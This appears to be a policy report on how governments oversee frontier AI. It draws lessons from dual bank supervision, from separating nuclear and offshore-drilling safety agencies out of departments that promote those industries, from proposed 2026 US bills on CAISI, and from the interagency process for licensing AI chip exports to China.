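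Between 1996 and 2010, federal bank supervisors were much tougher than state supervisors. They made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades. The two differed most in rating a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. While a federal supervisor was in charge, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

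The federal supervisors might have been too harsh rather than more accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks afterwards. More banks failed in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. For an individual bank, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between its federal and state ratings was associated with a 40 per cent higher likelihood of severe distress later. The economists checked whether supervisors disagree more about complicated banks, which may also be riskier, and the result held. They concede that they can't prove that leniency caused the distress.

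The start of the rotation is even more relevant to AI, because it replaced joint supervision with alternating supervision. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks that switched with similar banks and thrifts (savings banks) that did not. The banks under alternating supervision got better ratings, had lower expenses and held slightly less equity relative to their assets. The economists assume that the stricter supervisor had prevailed in the joint examinations. If so, joint supervision was like having two reviewers who can each block a release. Alternation left only one of them at each examination, which can still look like double-checking on an organisation chart.

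State supervisors seem to have been lenient mostly because they worried about the local economy. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap between state and federal supervisors by around 50 per cent. The gap was also wider in states that spent less of their supervisory budget on training and had fewer experienced examiners. The published abstract reports "no support for regulator self-interest", including hopes of a job in the industry, as a reason for the leniency.

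That last finding is less solid than the rest. The study measures the revolving door by the share of a state's examiners who later found jobs in finance, and it treats the same share as a sign of good examiners. Strict states had more such moves, which might mean that good staff outweighed any temptation, not that there was no temptation. The economists also changed their interpretation. The abstract of a January 2012 version by Agarwal and colleagues still named regulatory capture as part of the explanation.

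Two of the four economists were working at Federal Reserve banks when the association of state bank supervisors sent formal comments on an early version of the study (CSBS, 2012). One side of the comparison therefore employed half the team, which is a reason to want a replication, though the rotation leaves little room for choosing favourable cases.

Rotation kept these banks from choosing their next examiner, but banks can switch regulators by changing their charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide became a thrift in 2007, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision, the fee-funded regulator that Kwak singled out. According to the official inquiry that Agarwal and colleagues cite, Countrywide's previous regulators had been scrutinising its property appraisals more closely and criticising a risky type of mortgage. The Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC both oversaw Washington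 Mutual, a $300 billion thrift that failed in 2008. Congressional investigators blamed the failure largely on delayed action, which they attributed to inconsistent oversight by the two agencies.

### What overlapping regulators cost firms

Double-checking also costs the firms something. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) estimated the cost for US public companies. They used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, then calculated each agency's share of the words on each topic. Their measure of fragmentation is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, so it is 0 if one agency writes everything and 0.5 if two agencies write half each. Nuclear materials scored below 0.4 and freedom of information about 0.95. They measured each company's exposure by weighting the topics by their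 prominence in its annual report.

By this measure, the average firm's exposure fell from about 0.85 to 0.75 over the period, according to LeBow College of Business' *Regulators and Gatekeepers* (2023). When a firm's exposure rose by one standard deviation, its overhead costs rose the following year by 3.8 per cent of a standard deviation, or about one cent per dollar of assets. Its productivity fell by 3.2 per cent of a standard deviation, and its return on assets by 4.7 to 5 per cent. The same increase was associated with about six fewer competitors in the firm's industry, compared with a median of 26. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found, in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, that small firms became more likely to exit.

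The economists also asked whether repeated or contradictory demands hurt firms more. They reasoned that agencies rarely contradict each other in documents they write together, and found weaker effects on firms that dealt mostly with jointly written topics, so they conclude that inconsistency is the larger problem. For overhead costs, however, the estimated effect fell by only about a fifth, from 0.545 to 0.432. Either agencies that write together still contradict each other fairly often, or repetition alone is also expensive.

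Other studies broadly agree. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* reports that fragmentation deters takeovers, and attributes this to conflicting rules rather than strict ones. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that redundant bureaucracy in China was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors in public-private partnerships, although the relationship was not linear.

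One study, however, by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, found that firms spent less on lobbying when fragmentation rose, perhaps because they no longer knew which agency to approach. That fits Laffont and Martimort's idea that divided regulators are harder to capture. But firms with falling profits may also just have less to spend on lobbyists.

### From thousands of banks to a handful of developers

These cost estimates can't be applied directly to AI. Kalmenovitz and colleagues exclude presidential documents, such as the June 2026 order, from their measure. The measure would capture little of voluntary testing agreements or classified tests. Frontier developers are also unusual firms, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can afford to answer the same questions twice, while a small rival may not be able to. The finding on entry therefore probably applies to AI better than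 the estimated size of the overhead costs does, and it is a reason to reserve a second review for models above a high capability threshold.

The banking study needed many banks and fifteen years of ratings to reveal the gap between supervisors. Reviewers of frontier models see far fewer cases, and a danger they miss may not become apparent for a long time. So ordinary releases alone won't reveal whether one body is too lenient or whether two bodies make the same mistakes.

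Officials could find out by having specialists prepare, say, 50 models with known dangerous capabilities, mix them with safe ones and give the whole set to both bodies without revealing which is which. If each body misses 10 of the 50 and their mistakes are unrelated, about 2 of the dangerous models should get past both. If they share evidence half the time, as in the table, the figure is about 6, and if they are effectively running one test, it is 10. A sample of 50 gives only a rough answer, but it would usually distinguish 2 from 10.

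Supervisors may have more reason to be lenient in AI than in banking. State bank supervisors were more lenient when local jobs were at risk, and also with large banks, possibly because those banks pay higher fees, employ more people or are harder to understand. A government that hosts only a few frontier developers has a large stake in each of them. A second body gives some protection if its officials have less to lose from a delay, but very little if both bodies answer to the same minister.

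Developers can also shop for a reviewer more easily than banks could. Countrywide had to change its charter to switch regulators, but under the US arrangements of 2026, testing before release is voluntary, so a developer could submit a model to the body it expects to be milder and publicise the result. Double-checking works only if the developer can't substitute one review for the other.

### Choosing an arrangement

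One reviewer should be the default. One is enough when officials can easily reverse a mistaken release, or when a second body would only reread the first one's results. In those cases, the money for a second body is better spent on staff training and on tests that the existing reviewer designs itself. The banking evidence gives some support for this, since states that spent more of their budgets on training were less lenient, while the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

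If the dangers call for different expertise, as hacking and biological weapons do, two bodies with separate subjects are better than one, because somebody competent looks at each danger. But each danger still has only one reviewer, who, at the error rates used above, misses 20 per cent of the models that pose it. A safe model has to pass both reviews, so its chance of being wrongly stopped is 19 per cent, the same as with two reviewers on one subject. The mandates also have to assign responsibility for any danger that belongs to neither subject, or the split will leave it unchecked.

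Two bodies should check the same thing only if missing a dangerous release would be many times worse than wrongly stopping a safe one, and if each body gathers its own evidence. Either body should then be able to hold a release, at least until further tests settle any disagreement. If both must agree before a release can be held, the government would do better with a single body.

The rule favours keeping both CAISI and the NSA as reviewers of cyber capabilities in the United States, provided the NSA's classified knowledge leads to different tests. Each would record its result before seeing the other's. If either placed a model above the threshold, the model would count as covered until a further examination settled it. If officials with security clearances ran the planted cases and found that the two bodies missed the same models, one of them should do the testing alone. No body can yet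 designate a model for biological capabilities, so the government needs a first reviewer with that power before it considers a second.

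## Separating safety oversight from promotion of the industry

Two careful reviewers can still be too lenient if both work for a department whose main job is to help the industry grow. The usual remedy is to move safety oversight out of that department. Governments have tried this in nuclear power and offshore drilling, with mixed results.

### How one mission crowds out the other

An agency with two missions rarely abandons either openly, but its managers tend to favour the one with visible results when they decide where to put staff, whom to promote and which delays to defend. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that if an employer rewards the tasks that are easy to measure, employees shift their effort towards them, even when other tasks matter just as much. A teacher paid by test results, for example, has less reason to teach anything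 that isn't on the test. Eric Biber applied a similar argument to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), where he expects agencies to neglect a secondary goal that is hard to measure and interferes with the main one.

Safety gains are often harder to measure than industry growth. Annual figures include investment and jobs but not prevented accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency head serves for two years in an industry with a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year. The head moves half the safety staff to work on faster approvals, which raises the annual chance to 4 per cent. The chance of a two-year term without a disaster falls only from 96 to 92 per cent. If the higher risk persists for 25 years, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 40 to 64 per cent. The head gets credit for the faster approvals, while any disaster will probably happen under a successor.

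Funding and politics usually both favor promotion over safety. A finance ministry notices lost revenue, and firms and their workers complain about a delayed project, while the people an accident would hurt don't yet know who they are. This can happen without any firm doing anything, so it isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, although it makes capture easier.

Combining the missions also has advantages. Agencies that promote a technology attract people who understand it, and an agency with both missions can weigh benefits against dangers. An agency that only handles safety may be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an accident but seldom for delaying a useful product.

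### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1974

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. In 1961 the AEC gave its regulatory staff their own director, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and safety.

After holding its own hearings, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. No single accident prompted the split. In 1971 a federal appeals court had ruled that the AEC's environmental reviews fell short of the law. In hearings that began the following year, experts from the AEC's own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work. The 1973 oil crisis then gave the White House a reason to want one agency for energy research. The Act gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission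 (NRC), and reactor development and the weapons programme to a research agency that became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

The official inquiry came only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices. It concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. These findings are less surprising given that the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and rules.

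The problem did not fully go away with time either. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general reported that a wish to spare the owner expense had driven much of the decision, even though the agency had no duty to promote nuclear power. In May 2025, half a century after the split, a presidential order restored part of the AEC's mission to promote nuclear power. It told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

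### The Minerals Management Service, 2010

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. *Deep Water* (2011), the National Commission's report on the spill, found that MMS had a built-in incentive to promote drilling and that revenue had taken priority over safety. It also found that MMS lacked the money, training and petroleum engineers to enforce drilling safety.

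The Interior Secretary had ordered MMS split up within a month of the explosion. One bureau now handles leasing, another handles safety and environmental enforcement, and a separate office collects the revenue. The enforcement bureau started work in October 2011. GAO concluded in 2016 that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement, and that the bureau still relied on pre-disaster policies. The split did not supply the engineers MMS had lacked, and the bureau had to compete for them with oil companies that paid more.

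In *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), Christopher Carrigan argues instead that MMS mostly did what Congress, successive presidents and much of the public wanted, which was to produce more oil at home. If he is right, the pressure came from above the agency, and a separate safety bureau under the same Interior Secretary remains exposed to it. The National Commission partly allowed for this by recommending that Congress create a safety agency whose director would serve a fixed term, but Congress never did.

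### Japan's nuclear regulator, 2012

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked the agency's work, but both failed to prevent the accident. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut its power, and three reactors melted down.

The Japanese parliament's investigation commission, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but had not made TEPCO act. In effect, TEPCO had come to direct its regulators, because it knew more than they did and they shared its interest in keeping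 reactors running.

In September 2012 a Nuclear Regulation Authority with five commissioners replaced both bodies. It is attached to the environment ministry but decides independently. The law also restricted the return of the authority's staff to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that officials would not make decisions with their next post in mind.

Japan's split changed decisions more visibly than the American splits did. In 2024 Japan's nuclear regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, its first refusal under the post-accident rules. Reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency praised the regulator's independence in 2016, but told it to strengthen its inspections and to recruit and train more staff. Most of its first employees came from the agency it replaced, and it had to absorb a technical support organisation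 in 2014 to gain expertise.

The industry suffered as well. Of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident, 14 were back in operation by the end of 2024, although court rulings and local opposition also kept reactors shut. The industry's promoters have since regained some influence. A 2023 law allowed reactors to run beyond 60 years and let the economy ministry decide their operating lifetimes. The authority accepted the change by four votes to one.

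These cases support only tentative lessons, because governments reorganised the agencies after they had failed, and there are no identical agencies that kept both missions to compare them with. Still, in all three, the new structure achieved less than its supporters hoped when the old staff stayed and political leaders still wanted the industry to expand. Japan made the biggest changes to who made decisions and which jobs officials could take next, and it also shows the clearest change in behaviour.

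### AI testers in departments that promote AI

The main government bodies that test or regulate frontier models all belong to larger institutions that also promote AI. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress see a conflict between that mission and safety testing. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025, the department gave the institute its present name and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. The EU's AI Office enforces rules on general-purpose models from within the European Commission, which that same month announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing sites. The office has had units for both AI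 safety and AI innovation since it opened.

Housing safety oversight and industry promotion in the same department has produced different results in Britain and the United States. Transformer notes that the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI has more staff and money than CAISI. It is also better connected, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

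UK AISI's record does not prove that the conflict of missions is harmless. Developers usually want to know about flaws they can fix before release, so finding them hardly interferes with the growth mission. The conflict would become serious if a test result could stop a profitable release, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI has that power. The AI Office is closer to a real test because it enforces binding rules.

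CAISI's worst troubles in 2026 also came from above the Commerce Department. The White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc's July report, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the head of NIST was its acting director. Former officials cited in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said CAISI staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring CAISI influence and money, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Moving CAISI to another department under the same president would not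 address that fear.

### Possible homes for frontier testing

Transformer reports that members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Departments, and Gold adds that some people have suggested moving it to the White House. The table compares the four most developed options. The entries on cooperation and interests are judgements, because no government has tried all four.

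| Home | Expertise | Secrecy | Firms likely to cooperate | Interests it would absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone unit in Commerce | CAISI's model testers, with weaker ties to NIST's laboratories | Low for most work, so it could publish | The large US developers that already have agreements | Growth, exports and investment |
| Energy and its laboratories | Nuclear and biological weapons; supercomputing | High for weapons work | Most US developers, some of which are already computing partners | The department's own AI and computing projects |
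| Intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Cyber attack and defence; foreign threats | Very high, so outsiders could not check results | Defence suppliers; others might hold back unless the law compelled them | Military and intelligence uses of the same models |
| Independent agency | Little of its own until it took over or hired testers | Whatever Congress chose | Uncertain without a legal duty | Few at first, later perhaps those of its funders and its staff's former employers |

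Keeping oversight in the Commerce Department would cause the least disruption. Gold reports that much of the industry wants CAISI as its main contact because of CAISI's technical skill and existing agreements with companies. Firms may prefer CAISI because it is competent, or because it cannot make them do anything. A stand-alone unit within the department would have direct access to the Commerce Secretary, but the secretary would still be responsible for growth.

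The Department of Energy would be best suited to evaluating biological and nuclear risks. But it would be an odd choice for anyone worried about combining safety oversight with promotion, because it descends from the half of the Atomic Energy Commission that developed reactors. It also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its partners' products.

An intelligence agency has a less obvious conflict of interest, because when a model finds a flaw in widely used software, defenders can repair it or spies can use it against foreign networks. An agency that does both jobs may prefer to keep the flaw secret, or to keep a dangerous model available for its own use. Commerce's objection that companies would stop volunteering their models applies only if testing is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced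 on 10 November 2026, that would make developers give the NSA access to their models before release, under rules written by Commerce. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. Requiring access would secure it from companies within reach of US law, but would not help outsiders judge the results. The NSA would also have to review chemical and biological dangers outside its main expertise.

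An independent agency would, in theory, separate oversight from promotion most cleanly, but it would start slowly. It could take over CAISI's staff, much as the NRC took over the AEC's regulators. That staff is so small that a few resignations during the move could leave the agency without most of its expertise in a subject.

As long as testers can only advise, these drawbacks make separation hard to justify. CAISI would gain more from a protected right to publish and a director who is hard to dismiss than from being moved. The case for separation becomes much stronger if Congress lets a test result block a release. The official who decides whether to block it should then not also be responsible for the industry's growth, even if CAISI's testers stay where they are.

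### The two bills in December 2026

Congress has considered both a modest law for CAISI and a much broader one. At the start of December 2026 it had enacted neither.

The modest bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. It was introduced on 18 June and the House science committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The bill's main sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, withdrew amendments to raise the funding and to lift a cap on the number of specially paid technical experts.

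The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in a text dated two days before introduction, would keep CAISI inside NIST. It would make CAISI legally responsible for both measuring risks and ensuring continued US leadership in AI. Under that text, the Commerce Secretary could decide not to study moving CAISI, although Transformer presents the study as something the bill calls for. Any study would consider only locations within the Commerce Department. A separate Senate bill, described in Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), would also authorise CAISI within NIST.

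Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published the broader proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as a discussion draft in June. It would have the Commerce Secretary set up CAISI without tying it to NIST. The centre would again be meant both to speed up AI adoption and to measure national security risks. It would also license private organisations to audit developers. Most Democrats disliked the draft's limits on state AI laws, and Transformer judged in the summer that these limits left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

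The sponsors then took out the rules for frontier models and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the auditors. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary would also appoint the under secretary. This arrangement resembles the AEC's after 1961, when a separate director handled safety under the same leaders who promoted the industry.

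Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the version she summarised on 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, but that she had not released the full text. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

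Obernolte still hopes that a bill from the summer will pass before Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill it describes would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which matches FedScoop's figures for the Great American AI Act draft, not those in H.R. 9363. Whichever bill he means, little time remains, because bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

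### What a statute protects

The executive branch created CAISI and can abolish it. A statute such as H.R. 9363 would prevent that. The bill would also give CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Under those clauses, the May 2026 instruction that CAISI stay out of interagency meetings would have been unlawful. Secure legal status might also help CAISI recruit people who could earn far more at a developer.

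The protection has large gaps. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director for no fixed term. Under US law, whoever appoints an official can generally also dismiss them, unless a statute provides otherwise. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so a compliant director could withhold them at the White House's request. Congress would authorise $20 million a year but would still have to approve the money annually, and the section would expire after five years.

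Another clause would bar any government from using information a developer gives CAISI to regulate that developer's related activities. This would encourage developers to be open with CAISI, but could also stop Commerce from acting on a danger a developer had disclosed. The text is unclear on whether the ban covers results from CAISI's own tests.

A president can weaken an agency without repealing the law that created it. Congress established CISA by statute in 2018, but the agency has still lost staff recently. The NRC has by law had five commissioners with fixed terms since the 1970s, yet President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A fixed term would therefore protect CAISI's director less than it appears to. Requiring CAISI to send every evaluation to Congress by a set date might work better, because members of both parties would notice a missing report.

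## Licensing advanced chips through several departments

CAISI and the NSA have no agreed way to settle a disagreement about a model. Departments that disagree about a chip export have had one since December 1995, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 12981. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), lets the State, Defense and Energy Departments review any export licence application that Commerce receives, and it sets a time limit for each stage of a dispute. The detailed rules are in *Part 750*, BIS's regulation on processing applications.

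### From filing to decision

An exporter applies to BIS, and a 90-day clock starts when BIS registers the application. BIS then has nine days to ask for missing information, decide the case itself or refer it to the other departments. Those departments have 30 days from referral to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the supporting statute and regulation. If a department misses the deadline, it counts as having no objection.

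If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Officials from the four departments sit on it, but they normally don't vote. The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, hears them and decides alone within 14 days. Any department can appeal within five days to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote within 11 days. A department that loses there has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board. The Commerce Secretary chairs this board, which consists of the four department heads and also votes within 11 days. A department that loses there has five days to appeal to the president.

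Each appeal must be in writing. A Senate-confirmed official can sign the first, but the department head must sign the next two. Few cabinet secretaries will want to do that over a single shipment, so the signature rule probably ends most disputes early.

Suppose BIS registers an application to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company on 9 December 2025, the day after President Trump announced that he would allow such sales. State thinks the buyer cannot keep military customers from using the chips, and the other three departments want to approve the sale. The table shows how the case would proceed if everyone used all the time allowed.

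| Stage | Time allowed | Last day | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS refers the application | 9 days | 18 December | State, Defense and Energy receive it |
| Departments make recommendations | 30 days | 17 January | State recommends denial |
| Operating Committee | 14 days | 31 January | The chair approves the sale |
| First appeal | 5 days | 5 February | An assistant secretary of state appeals |
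| Advisory Committee | 11 days | 16 February | It votes 3 to 1 to approve |
| Second appeal | 5 days | 21 February | The Secretary of State appeals |
| Review Board | 11 days | 4 March | It votes 3 to 1 to approve |
| Appeal to the president | 5 days | 9 March | The Secretary of State writes to the president |

The stages add up to exactly 90 days. The president has no deadline.

The Operating Committee forces a decision, because its chair can rule even when the departments disagree. State can appeal as far as the president, but if it misses any of its five-day deadlines, the previous decision stands. State can't block the licence on its own, so the procedure is weaker than the rocket-launch rule, under which any station can hold the launch.

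The order originally gave a fifth vote to an arms control agency that became part of the State Department in 1999. The four remaining departments can split two to two, and neither the order nor the regulation has a rule for breaking ties.

A single department can still delay a case by asking questions. It has ten days after referral to request missing information, and under the order it can ask again once it has the answers. Days spent waiting for the exporter's answers don't count towards the 90 days. If State asked two rounds of questions in the example and Nvidia took 20 days to answer each, the case would reach the president on 18 April without anyone missing a deadline. The clock also stops for checks on the buyer, for assurances from a foreign government, and whenever the exporter agrees to wait. An exporter who is still negotiating conditions has little choice but to agree.

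Commerce can delay a case more easily, by doing nothing. If State doesn't respond, it is treated as consenting, but Commerce's silence has no legal effect, so a late licence isn't granted automatically. The order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

The exporter has some protection against refusal. BIS must announce an intended denial within five days of deciding on it, with reasons and any changes that might save the application. The exporter then has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day. The exporter then has 45 more days to appeal inside Commerce, but nobody outside the government can appeal an approval.

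### Backlogs at BIS

In the 2023 fiscal year BIS took 38 days on average to process an application, according to Marine Link. It handled 37,943 applications and denied 2 per cent.

BIS processed license applications erratically in 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that BIS had put applications on hold in February and faced a growing backlog. By August, processing had stopped and restarted several times, according to the same outlet's *US export licensing has almost become stagnant, former official says* (2025). The former official blamed staff cuts. Some BIS employees blamed the bureau's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, and told reporters he micromanaged it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* also lists a long government shutdown as a cause.

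BIS is small for its workload. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) puts its staff at 500, who also control exports of aircraft and much else. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that by April 2026 staff turnover had reached nearly 20 per cent and the number of licences processed had fallen by about a quarter. If applications had stayed at the 2023 level, a drop that large would add about 9,500 unprocessed cases in a year. In January, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that Congress was moving to give BIS $235 million. Even with that money, BIS could not quickly replace experienced licensing officers.

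Tom's Hardware reports an average turnaround of 76 days for licence applications, twice the 2023 figure but still within the 90-day limit. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports a survey in which 56 per cent of firms said their licences took more than 180 days on average, and 33 per cent said more than 300. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers, nobody could verify their answers, and firms with long waits had more reason to reply. Both accounts could be accurate, because a few very slow applications would barely raise an average over tens of thousands of mostly routine ones.

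### The H20

Nvidia weakened its H20 chip so that it could legally sell it in China. By April 2025 US officials had spent months preparing to restrict it anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club that cost $1 million a head, and the White House put the plan on hold. KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that Nvidia had also promised to invest in American data centres.

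The reprieve ended on 9 April, the day that story appeared, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Commerce used an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company for named items without a general rule. AMD's MI308 chip came under the same requirement. Nvidia said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

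The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales. Trump said publicly that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down. The president had therefore negotiated a price directly with the applicant, which the licensing procedure does not provide for. It is not publicly known whether Commerce asked State, Defense and Energy for recommendations, or what they recommended. China then told its companies not to use the H20, citing security concerns, so the deal produced less trade than either side wanted.

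### The H200

Nvidia next wanted to sell China a reduced version of Blackwell, its best chip at the time. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials stopped that before Trump met Xi Jinping in the autumn, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. The compromise was the H200, which was older than Blackwell but, by one think tank's estimate, almost six times as powerful as the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, supported selling it. Lutnick said Trump and Huang had discussed the sale "more than a dozen times", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*.

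Trump announced the decision to allow H200 sales to China on 8 December 2025, with 25 per cent going to the government. Newsmax's *US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) reported on 18 December that Commerce had sent licence applications to State, Energy and Defense. Rubio's success over Blackwell shows that a department could influence the president before he decided. But the formal review of the H200 began after the president had chosen the outcome, which left the departments to argue about buyers and conditions.

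In January 2026, Commerce stopped presuming that it would deny such licences and began judging each case separately. Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) lists the conditions. An independent laboratory had to test the chips, China could receive no more than half as many as American customers bought, and buyers had to show adequate security and could not use the chips for military purposes.

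Officials negotiated the more detailed conditions with Nvidia. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays a Semafor report, officials wanted sellers to know who a buyer's cloud customers were and to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called the demand about cloud customers a deal-killer, and the company wanted vetting to begin at tens of thousands of chips. Teter told more than a dozen officials on a January call that the president "wants this to go fast."

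Chinese buyers took part indirectly. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes a congressional committee's summary of Teter's testimony in December 2026. By that account, Commerce gave Nvidia its draft conditions, Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Kessler asked Teter to present the Chinese companies' position to the agencies. Whether officials accepted any of the edits is unclear. In response to the Semafor report, BIS said that agencies routinely discuss conditions with companies and that State, Defense, Energy and Commerce all approve the final versions.

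The departments did have some influence. The Business Times' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* reported that Commerce had finished its analysis by 3 February, but State was holding out for tougher restrictions. In the worked example, the Operating Committee's chair would have ruled three days earlier, and State would have had two days left to appeal. The article does not indicate that the chair had ruled or that State had appealed. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review*, took State's resistance as evidence that the licences carried real risks.

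Later in the year, by contrast, Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. That would not necessarily break the rules, since the chair of the Operating Committee may overrule the other departments. It would break them if Commerce issued a licence without first taking a formal objection to the committee. It is unclear from the reports which happened.

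### Approved chips and delivered chips

Licence records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released some under a power in the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the current controls. Nvidia and AMD had applied to send China 3.4 million chips, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them (about 26 per cent) across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

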